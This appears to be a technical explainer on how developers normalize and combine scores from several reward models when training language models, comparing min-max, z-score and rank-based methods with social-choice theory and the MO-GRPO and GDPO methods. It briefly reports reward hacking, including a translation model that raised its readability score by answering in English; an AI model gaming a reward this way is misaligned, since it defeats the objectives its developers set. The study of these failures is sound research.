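# Normalizing the outputs of multiple reward models in multi-objective and pluralistic alignment

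## Why reward models do not share a scale

A reward model assigns a numerical score to a response, given its prompt. AI developers use reward models to train language models such as chatbots. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training method makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually want more than one quality from a chatbot, so many train it on several reward models at once. One model may score how helpful a response is and another how harmless, or each may represent the judgments of a different person or group. The training method needs one number per response, which developers commonly get by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results.

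The scores in that sum have no common unit, though adding them requires one. Like Celsius and Fahrenheit, two reward models can differ in where zero lies and in how much one point represents, but there is no conversion table for their scores. These differences come from how reward models learn their scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models for text start out as language models. Developers usually add a small final layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They then train the model on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), people recognize acceptable behavior far more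 easily than they can define it.

A comparison is not a score, so some assumption has to connect the two. Developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a probability of one half of being chosen, and the higher-scoring response's probability approaches 1 as the gap between the scores grows. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability of the annotators' actual choices. This is equivalent to minimizing a total loss in which each comparison contributes log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.31 at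 1 and 0.01 at 4.6.

### Training on a weighted sum

The model under training is called the policy, because one can view it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the same model before this stage of training. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference policy, r₁ to rₙ for the reward models and w₁ to wₙ for their objective weights. The standard objective is then to choose π so as to maximize

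average of [w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The last term is the KL penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and β sets the price of moving away. Developers accept this brake because reward models make mistakes and a policy under training tends to find them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, explain that staying near the reference policy can limit this exploitation, known as reward hacking, though it does not repair the errors themselves.

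Separate rewards can represent different qualities of a response or different people's preferences. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, fitted one reward model to comparisons about helpfulness and another to comparisons about harmlessness, and used a weighted sum of the raw scores as their baseline. ArmoRM, a widely downloaded open model, predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained a reward model that infers a summary of a user's tastes from a few of their choices and scores responses accordingly. Using separate rewards for different people keeps visible the disagreements that a single model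 fitted to everyone's comparisons resolves without showing them. Halpern and colleagues argue that this makes the single model a method of aggregating preferences, whether or not its developers think of it as one.

The objective has a well-known exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp((w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y))/β).

Training changes the odds between two responses to a prompt by a factor that depends only on the gap between their scores under each reward model, multiplied by that model's weight. Doubling every score of r₁ therefore has the same effect as doubling w₁, so a weight has no meaning apart from the unit of the reward it multiplies.

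In practice, developers approach this optimum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy in small steps. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). GRPO samples several responses to one prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how far training raises or lowers that response's probability.

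### What the Bradley–Terry model leaves open

Since the formula contains only a difference of scores, adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. The amount can vary from prompt to prompt, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit any set of comparisons equally well for any function C. Poddar and colleagues give an example of two reward functions that comparisons can't distinguish, where one scores a pair of responses 100 and 50 and the other scores them 50 and 0.

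The arbitrary offset C(x) does not affect a policy that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, because it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. But it does affect any method that compares raw scores across reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the median or minimum of several models' scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They fixed the offset by adding a small term to the training objective that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxic or not, do not have this arbitrary offset.

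The size of the gaps is a subtler matter. Turning the formula around gives

gap = log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of preferring the first response. A 73% preference yields a gap of about 1, a 99% preference about 4.6 and a 99.9% preference about 6.9. So the gap reflects how consistently the choices come out one way. Wang and colleagues point out how oddly this behaves at the top of the scale. Take two responses that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β equal to 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by ten, though a reader would find little to choose between them if the reference answer was already good.

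Suppose one annotator picks the short answer over the long one 73 times in 100, and another picks the long answer 99 times in 100. If each annotator's reward model gets a weight of 1, the sum favors the long answer by 3.6, and training with β equal to 1 multiplies its odds by about 37. The steadier annotator's preference dominates even though the weights are equal. The same arithmetic applies to groups, with p as the chance that a randomly drawn member prefers the first response. A group that splits 73 to 27 has a gap of 1, and one that splits 99 to 1 has a gap of 4.6. Whether a steadier annotator or a more united group also cares more is a separate and disputed question.

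Poddar and colleagues make the stronger claim that binary comparisons inherently lack information about scale. Their 100-and-50 example shows only that the offset is free, since the gap is 50 under both functions. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and annotators judge the same pair many times, the frequencies of their choices determine the gap. But preference data are sparse. A pair with only one label looks perfectly consistent, and the formula has no finite answer for perfectly consistent labels.

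*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gives the example of a player who has won all five games against an opponent. If p is the player's probability of winning, the likelihood is p⁵, which is highest at p = 1, so the estimated gap in ability is infinite. Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist only when, however the players are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Reward models have the same problem. A target probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite gap in reward, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes, and ordinary training sets that target for every labeled pair, even when the winner was only marginally better.

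Real reward models still produce finite scores. One network has to score every prompt, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gaps between scores. The other limits depend on developers' choices about training length and regularization. The loss on a comparison keeps falling as its gap widens and never reaches zero, so further training tends to widen the gaps of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, call the resulting extreme scores "over-rewarding." Regularization counters this by adding a penalty for extreme values. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), for example, describes predicted preferences converging to 1 as a common failure and adds a term that limits the growth of the gaps.

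There is no standard for either choice. Developers commonly train reward models for one pass over the data, but according to *RewardBench 2* (2025), several recent projects got strong results with two or more. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) used three passes to measure memorization, even though one pass gave the best accuracy (72% against 69% on one of its two datasets). Each of these decisions can change a reward's unit, though none is meant to set how much that reward counts against another.

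A reward model's scores can also depend on which responses were compared. Some preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that in such cases the best-fitting scores depend on how often each response appeared in the comparisons.

### How far apart the scores are

The differences are large in practice. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. They scored every entry in each model's vocabulary, which ranged from 128,000 to 256,000 words and word fragments, and compared the models on the entries they shared. The table shows five of the ten models, with standard deviations calculated from the published variances.

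| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 3.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 3.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.03 | below 0.04 |

The first two rows are successive versions of one developer's model, with the same base model and size, yet their means differ by 21 points and their spreads by a factor of more than three. The spreads in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 100. If a developer added the models' raw scores on these answers with equal weights, ArmoRM's scores would have almost no effect on the result. Most of the "answers" were fragments unlike anything a chatbot would write, so the spreads on realistic responses will be different. The models also had different training objectives. ArmoRM predicts absolute ratings, so the Bradley–Terry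 model cannot explain all of the differences.

Zeng and colleagues tested a case closer to that of a developer with several objectives. They trained separate reward models from the same base model, Pythia-1.4B, each on a different preference dataset. The datasets covered helpfulness, harmlessness, summarization, web-based question answering and general conversation. They then ran all the reward models on the same harmlessness test set. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses had clearly different means and variances across reward models, so changing the training data alone is enough to change the scale.

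Reward models can score on different scales even when they are trained on the same data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had them score the same responses from 1 to 20. For the response that annotators had accepted, the median variance across the ten models ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of roughly two points. Much of this variation came from models scoring both responses to a prompt higher or lower by similar amounts. On reasoning prompts, the average variance was 4.71 for a single score but only 0.09 for the gap between the accepted and rejected responses. On chat prompts, the gap still had an average variance of 2.37. Some of that may come from models that stretch their gaps more than others, and some from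 real disagreement about which response is better, but the variances do not show how much comes from each.

Video reward models show the same pattern. *RewardVerse* (2026) compares six whose native ranges differ, so it first maps their scores onto a scale from 1 to 5. Two models' scores still cluster near the bottom of that scale, and two other models give many scores near the top. Mapping scores to the same range evidently does not give them the same distribution.

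Some researchers avoid comparing score gaps across models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, evaluated 27 reward models and policies and used score gaps only within a single model, because each model defines its own scale. Across models, they compared how often each one ranked a pair correctly, which rescaling does not change. This works for evaluation, but a developer who trains one policy on several rewards has to decide how gaps in one model's scores compare with gaps in another's, and giving each reward a weight of 0.5 does not settle this. "Equal weight" could mean that the two rewards have the same spread over some set of responses, that they have the same distance from worst to best, or that only the order of the responses counts. It could also mean nothing until someone has looked at the policies that different weights produce. These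 readings lead to different trained models, and the dispute is over which, if any, is right.

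## Min-max, z-score and quantile normalization, with an example in which they disagree

Developers who put rewards on a common scale mostly use one of three formulas. They apply the formula to each reward model's scores separately, then multiply by the objective weights and add. All three formulas place a score relative to a reference sample, a set of responses that the same reward model has scored. The sample is often just a handful of responses to one prompt. A score s becomes:

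- under min-max normalization, (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest);
- under z-score normalization, (s − mean) / standard deviation;
- under quantile normalization, (number of sampled responses scoring below s) / (size of the sample).

The standard deviation here is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for training language models to design molecules, computes it this way for each reward within each group of responses.

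If a reward model gives every response in the sample the same score, min-max and z-score normalization both divide zero by zero. Developers avoid this by adding a tiny number to the denominator, which makes all the normalized scores zero. In *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a recommender system to rank lists of items, an objective that scores all the sampled lists equally therefore has no influence on which list wins.

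### What each formula keeps

Doubling all of a reward model's scores, or adding 100 to each, changes none of the three results. In the min-max and z-score formulas, the 100 drops out in the subtraction and the factor of two cancels in the division. Quantile normalization uses only the order of the responses, which neither change affects. All three methods therefore remove the arbitrary unit, so a reward model no longer gains influence when longer training stretches all its gaps in proportion. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, lists a similar reason for normalizing people's preferences in voting and in dividing goods: without it, anyone could outweigh the others by reporting enormous numbers.

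Min-max and z-score normalization preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, so a gap three times as large as another stays three times as large. The number each method subtracts cancels when weighted sums are compared. The methods therefore differ there only in what they divide by, which is the range for min-max and the standard deviation for z-scores.

Quantile normalization keeps the order of the scores but discards the size of the gaps between them. A response gets the same normalized score whether it outscores the next-ranked response by 0.1 points or by 6. Taking the exponential of every raw score changes the gaps greatly but leaves the normalized scores the same, because it preserves the order.

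Some researchers use "normalization" for a step that only shifts the scores. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that some earlier multi-objective methods subtract the lowest score for the prompt, while others use z-scores. MPO's own formula instead subtracts a number computed from the reference policy's responses. This shift matters when a method trains on whichever reward is lowest, as MPO can, but it doesn't rescale the scores.

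### Six responses and three winners

Suppose two reward models, A and B, score six responses to one prompt, and the developer weights the models equally. Each of the last four columns shows the responses' totals under a different method, with the winner in bold.

| Response | A | B | Raw sum | Min-max | Z-scores | Responses beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 11 | 31 | 1.55 | **1.61** | 7 |
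| b | 12 | 20 | **32** | **1.60** | 1.56 | 7 |
| c | 14 | 13 | 27 | 1.35 | 0.89 | **8** |
| d | 13 | 12 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.58 | 6 |
| e | 11 | 1 | 12 | 0.60 | −1.33 | 2 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −3.31 | 0 |

For each response, the last column adds the number of other responses it beats under A to the number it beats under B. Dividing the counts by six would turn them into quantile scores without changing the order.

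Response a leads b by 8 points under A, and b leads a by 9 points under B. So a beats b exactly when one point of A is worth more than 1.125 points of B. Adding the raw scores counts the points equally, so b wins. Doubling A's scores would make each original point of A worth two points of B, and a would win by 51 to 44.

Min-max gives the same winner as the raw sum because both reward models' scores run from 0 to 20. It divides every score by 20, so a point from one model still counts as much as a point from the other. Doubling A's raw scores would not change the min-max result.

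Z-scores divide A's scores by 5.96 and B's by 6.99, which makes a point of A worth 1.17 points of B. That is just enough for a to win. A has the smaller standard deviation because four of its six scores lie between 11 and 14, close to its mean of 11.7. B has two responses at the bottom of its scale and one at the top, all far from its mean of 9.5. Much of the difference comes from e, which scores 11 under A and 1 under B. No method comes near choosing e, yet it contributes a quarter of B's variance and almost none of A's. (Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when it computes the standard deviation. This shrinks all the z-scores by the same factor and doesn't change the winner.)

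No exchange rate would make c win. A point of A would have to be worth less than a third of a point of B for c to beat a, and more than 3.5 points of B for c to beat b. Counting the responses beaten selects c because it uses only the ranks and ignores the size of the gaps. Under A, a is 6 points ahead of c but only one place ahead. Under B, c is only 2 points ahead of a but two places ahead, because d lies between them. The comparison with b works the same way. Response c comes second under both reward models, while a and b each come first under one and fourth under the other.

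In training, the size of the totals matters as well as their order. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of a over f by about 5 on the min-max totals and by about 138 on the z-score totals. A developer who switches formulas without adjusting β also changes how far the policy moves.

Z-scores can also concentrate the training signal on a few responses. Under A, response f alone accounts for 47% of the total distance from the mean, and response a for another 34%. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, saw this problem while training LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. Their solution is a compromise between z-scores and ranks. They sort the scores, shrink each gap between neighbors with a logarithm, space the responses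 out according to the shrunken gaps, and map those positions onto a bell curve. A large gap still counts for more than a small one, but an outlier can't dominate. In all four kinds of task they trained on, the largest share of the signal from any single response was smaller than with z-scores.

Real rewards sometimes have shapes that make the formulas disagree. In a molecule-design test in *Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026), summing z-scores gave a hit ratio of 58.5, compared with 23.2 for summing min-max scores.

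### The same rules in social choice

Economists faced this problem long before reward models existed. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine several people's preferences into one decision, and a person's utility, like a reward model's score, has an arbitrary zero and unit. If we treat each reward model as a person and each response as an alternative, all three formulas have counterparts that theorists have studied in detail.

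Min-max corresponds to range normalization. Relative utilitarianism is the rule that gives each person's worst alternative a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then picks the alternative with the highest sum. The numbers between 0 and 1 have a meaning because, in this theory, people have preferences over lotteries as well as over sure outcomes. As Karni and Weymark (2024) explain in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, if an alternative has a utility of 0.7, as c does under A, the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of their best alternative and a 30% chance of their worst.

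The main theorem about this rule comes from Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*. It builds on Kenneth Arrow's result that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weakened Arrow's conditions, chiefly by allowing society's ranking to depend on how strong people's preferences are, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened set.

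A closely related proof in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) shows more clearly where the range comes from. It assumes that society respects unanimous preferences, treats everyone alike, and trades one person's gains against another's at a rate that depends only on those two people's preferences. It also assumes that this rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant alternatives, meaning ones that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the rest. Roughly speaking, this last condition stops middling alternatives from affecting the scale, so only the best and worst alternatives determine it. The standard deviation fails the condition because it depends on middling scores too.

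Börgers and Choo's proof requires at least three people, but many developers have only two rewards. Karni and Weymark prove a version for two, but they assume that equal differences on the 0-to-1 scale represent equally strong preferences for everyone, which they call a normative judgment. Relative utilitarianism still violates Arrow's original independence condition. In the example, removing f, which is last under both reward models, would change the min-max winner from b to a.

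Z-scores correspond to variance normalization, which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defended in 2020 in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly considered a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct and whose candidate theories measure the value of actions in different units. They wanted a scale that gives "equal say" to theories in which the person has equal confidence, and they made "equal say" precise in two ways.

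One argument for z-scores, from MacAskill and colleagues, is geometric. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from the nearest set of equal scores. With six options, the scores are a point in six-dimensional space, and the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. In the example, this distance is 14.6 for A and 17.1 for B, so B has more influence until z-scores equalize them. But the result depends on the measure of distance. If only the largest difference on any single option counts, the distance is half the range. A and B are then both 10 away and already have equal influence, as they do under min-max normalization. If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the rule is to equalize the average distance from the median. MacAskill and colleagues concede that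 straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

The paper's other argument for variance normalization borrows from the theory of voting power. Suppose nobody knows how the person's confidence will be divided among the theories, and one theory then receives slightly more of it. This will occasionally change the decision, and the new decision will be better by that theory's own standards. Under some assumptions about this ignorance, variance normalization is provably the only scale on which the expected improvement is the same for every theory. If only the chance of changing the decision has to be the same, regardless of how much the change matters, the scale must equalize the average gap between pairs of options instead. In the six-response example, replacing the standard deviation with either the distance from the median or the gap between pairs would make response a win by a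 wider margin than it does with z-scores.

Giving agents equal say does not guarantee that they all benefit. Treutlein (2023) models compromises between agents with different values in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, and objects that variance normalization can leave an agent worse off than with no compromise.

Quantile normalization corresponds to the Borda count, in which a voter gives each alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it. With six alternatives, the first choice gets 5 points and the last gets 0. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score of a response as the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn at random. In the example, if we draw one of the two reward models and one of the other five responses at random, response c wins with probability 0.8, and a and b each win with probability 0.7.

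The theoretical result here is of a different kind, because it describes what standard training already does. Suppose a developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single Bradley–Terry reward model to them. Given unlimited data and the freedom to score each response independently, the best-fitting scores r* reproduce each response's overall win rate:

Borda(y) = average over random responses z of σ(r*(y) − r*(z)).

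The right-hand side rises with r*(y), so the response with the higher Borda score also has the higher reward. If two annotators always chose as A and B would, a reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons would rank c first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, produces the same ordering. So a developer who trains one reward model on everyone's choices is, in theory, using the Borda count, while one who trains separate models and adds their z-scores is using a different rule. In practice the correspondence is less exact, as Halpern and colleagues point out, because the data are sparse and one network has to generalize across prompts and responses.

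None of these results refutes the others, because each assumes different conditions. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) similarly show that relative utilitarianism and two of its rivals, the unnormalized sum of utilities and the product of utilities, each amount to a different choice of common unit. They also show that choosing among these units requires further economic or ethical reasons.

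### All possible outcomes, or a sample of them

Theorems about range normalization assume a fixed list of alternatives with a known best and worst. A language model's alternatives are all the texts it could write, and nobody knows the highest or lowest score among them. Some methods assume a known range anyway, including Rewards-in-Context, which trains a model to aim for target scores written into its prompt, as Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. Most developers compute the scale from a sample. *OneTrans-GSR* and *C-MORAL* use the group of outputs generated for each prompt, while *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) uses fixed means and standard deviations computed from the starting model's responses.

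Normalizing over a sample of responses departs from the theory most for min-max. In the theory, an alternative counts toward the range however unlikely it is. In a sample of eight responses, an extreme response counts only if the policy happens to generate it, and larger samples tend to have wider ranges. The standard deviation and the Borda score already depend on how common each response is, so sampling departs less from the theory for them, though someone still has to decide which distribution to sample from.

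MacAskill and colleagues distinguish "narrow" normalization, done separately for each decision, from "broad" normalization across all the decisions a person might face. Rescaling within each prompt's group of responses is narrow. They prefer broad normalization, partly because narrow normalization does not allow a decision to matter more according to one theory than another. For example, a harmlessness reward model might give nearly equal scores to eight soup recipes, but a much lower score to one dangerous answer among eight replies to a question about medication. Z-scores computed within each group would have the same spread on both prompts.

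## The case for giving every reward equal spread (z-scores)

The argument for z-scores is that a reward should not have more influence on training merely because its scores vary more. The spreads of ready-made reward models can differ by a factor of 100, and much of that difference comes from training choices that were not meant to reflect each reward's importance. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation removes these differences, so any remaining emphasis on one reward over another is the developer's choice.

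### Fixed statistics

The earlier approach computed each reward's mean and standard deviation once, over a dataset, and kept them fixed. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on responses whose prompts list their scores from every reward model, rounded to one decimal place. They first rescaled each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset. Without that step, all responses would get almost the same label for a reward with a standard deviation of 0.04. When someone uses the trained model, however, the method converts the user's weights into target scores using each reward's minimum and maximum, so it relies on two different scales.

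In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a question-answering model on three rewards. The relevance and factual accuracy rewards give +1 or −1 for each piece of the answer, while the completeness reward is an open-ended score for the whole answer. Wang and colleagues list this work among the methods that apply z-scores, and Wu and colleagues mention z-scores when they explain their charts of the three rewards during training. They still had to choose weights (0.3, 0.5 and 0.3), and lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made the answers nearly 50% longer.

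Some developers still use fixed statistics, but since 2025 the debate has centered on GRPO, which computes new statistics for every prompt.

### How a widely spread reward takes over

GRPO already divides by a standard deviation, but when there are several rewards, it usually does so after adding them together. Dividing every total in the group by the same number doesn't change the balance between the individual rewards.

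Bai and colleagues show that, in GRPO, adding raw rewards gives the same result as z-scoring each reward and weighting it by its standard deviation. Any raw score can be written as r = μ + σz, where μ is the reward's mean in the group, σ its standard deviation and z the z-score. The sum of several rewards is therefore a constant plus σ₁z₁ + σ₂z₂ and so on, and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean.

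Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage across responses. A correlation of 1 means that the advantage rises in a straight line with the reward, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. Write T for the total of K rewards and σ_T for its standard deviation. The advantage is then

A = (T − mean of T) / σ_T.

Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number don't affect a correlation, so each reward Rᵢ correlates with A exactly as it does with T. The covariance of Rᵢ with the total is its covariance with itself, which is σᵢ², plus its covariances with all the other rewards, which we can call Xᵢ. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

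correlation of Rᵢ with A = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σᵢσ_T).

If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula becomes σᵢ/σ_T, where σ_T is the square root of σ₁² + … + σ_K², so influence is proportional to standard deviation. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and their correlations with it are 0.20 and 0.98. Squaring these correlations gives each reward's share of the variance in the advantage, which is about 4% for the narrow reward and 96% for the wide one.

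Ichihara and colleagues state the theorem for an infinitely large group of responses, but the algebra also holds for any finite group if the standard deviations and covariances are computed from that group.

This can happen even when two scores have similar averages. In the Japanese translation task that Ichihara and colleagues studied, one Llama model's translations of social media posts averaged 0.66 for accuracy and 0.74 for readability, but the standard deviations were 0.09 and 0.23. When trained with ordinary GRPO on the sum of the two scores, the model learned to raise its readability score by answering in English.

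### Normalizing before adding

MO-GRPO reverses the order of the two steps. It z-scores each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A = (R₁ − mean of R₁)/σ₁ + … + (R_K − mean of R_K)/σ_K.

Every term now has a variance of 1. The variance of the sum is K plus the correlations between all pairs of different rewards, with each pair counted twice. Call that extra part Y, and let Zᵢ be the sum of reward i's correlations with the others. Then

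correlation of Rᵢ with A = (1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y).

After z-scoring, each reward's correlation with the sum no longer depends on the rewards' original standard deviations. For K uncorrelated rewards, this correlation is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three. The rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore go from correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 to 0.71 each.

Z-scores also make each reward's unit and zero point irrelevant. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves every advantage unchanged. Ordinary GRPO lacks this property, because rescaling one reward can change which response has the higher total. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, lacks it for the same reason.

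Because z-scores are invariant to scale, z-scoring erases any weight applied before it. Multiplying a reward by 0.6 and then z-scoring it gives the same result as z-scoring it alone. Developers therefore have to apply weights afterward, when their effect is predictable. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its weight divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 3 and 1 produce correlations of 0.95 and 0.32, whatever units the reward models use. This predictability is arguably a better reason to use z-scores than equality itself, because developers who want unequal influence also need to know what their weights will do.

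### GDPO and the two-response case

A team at NVIDIA arrived at nearly the same method from a different complaint about GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute the advantage in three steps:

1. For each prompt, z-score every reward separately across the group of responses.
2. Multiply each z-score by its objective weight and add the results.
3. Normalize these sums again, using their mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, meaning all the responses to all the prompts in one training step.

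Without weights, the first two steps are the same as MO-GRPO. The third step stops the policy from moving further in each update when a reward is added, which would otherwise happen because the variance of the sum grows with the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without it. The third step preserves the balance between rewards set by the first two. The z-scores in each group already average zero, so the batch mean is also zero, and the step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number.

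They object that GRPO discards information. Suppose a prompt has two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. In one group, the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the second response earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The second group seems to provide a stronger training signal, but GRPO gives both groups the same normalized scores because, with only two responses, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between the totals.

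| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

(These figures use the version of the standard deviation that divides by n − 1. Dividing by n would turn 0.71 into 1 and 1.41 into 2.)

GDPO z-scores each reward separately. In the first group, one reward scores the responses differently and contributes ±0.71, while the other scores them the same and contributes nothing. In the second group, both rewards contribute ±0.71, so the advantage is twice as large as in the first, and the batch step preserves that ratio.

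The example is a fair criticism of dividing by the standard deviation of the total, but it doesn't show that each reward should be divided by its own standard deviation. Dropping the division also makes the second advantage twice the first, as the middle column shows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but say that, with more responses or more rewards, dropping the division only slightly increases the number of distinct advantage values over GRPO, while GDPO increases it much more. When they trained a model to call software tools without the division, it never learned the required output format.

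Counting distinct values is a doubtful way to judge a training signal, though. The plain-language summary of *GDPO* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, describes an accurate but wordy response and a brief but wrong one that receive identical scores under GRPO. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves a general version for rewards that vary continuously. If the rewards are summed first, the optimizer treats any two responses with the same total the same way. A weighted sum is meant to do this. A developer who adds accuracy and brevity with equal weights has declared the two responses equally good, and if they aren't, the weights are wrong.

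GDPO can also produce such ties, because it gives equal advantages to responses in a group whose weighted z-scores have the same sum. Liu and colleagues describe three responses, of which the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are all zero too, although Liu and colleagues write that they would not be. One reward is present exactly where the other is absent, so each response's two z-scores are opposites and add up to zero.

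The main effect of z-scoring each reward separately is to change how much the rewards count relative to one another. Suppose that out of four responses, one earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and one earns neither. GRPO treats the first three alike. GDPO, before its batch step, assigns 0.63 to the response with the first reward and 0.37 to each of those with the second, because the first reward is rarer in this group. If a share p of the responses earns a pass-or-fail reward, z-scoring sets the gap between passing and failing at 1/√(p(1 − p)). The gap is 2 when half the responses pass, 3.3 when one in ten passes, and 10 when one in a hundred passes, and it is just as large when failures are equally rare.

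Amplifying a rare success can help if the reward is hard to earn and the model would otherwise neglect it. But a success that is rare within a group isn't necessarily important, and giving rewards equal spread doesn't ensure equal progress on each. Liu and colleagues report that, under both GRPO and GDPO, models tend to maximize the easiest reward almost regardless of the weights. When they trained a model to solve math problems within a length limit, halving the weight on length hardly changed how often it exceeded the limit. They address this by changing the easy reward so that the model receives it only if the harder one reaches a set threshold.

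In the two-response case, equal influence can also let a small score gap cancel a large one. Suppose one reward model scores the first response 5 points higher and another scores the second 0.1 points higher. Z-scoring turns both gaps into scores of ±0.71, in opposite directions, so with equal weights the advantage is zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the original gaps correspond to preferences of 99.3% and 52.5%, the second being close to a coin toss. Larger groups reduce this effect but do not remove it.

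### Rewards that overlap

Bai and colleagues object that z-scoring each reward separately ignores correlations between them. If two rewards largely measure the same thing, adding their z-scores counts it twice, and if they are negatively correlated, much of the signal cancels.

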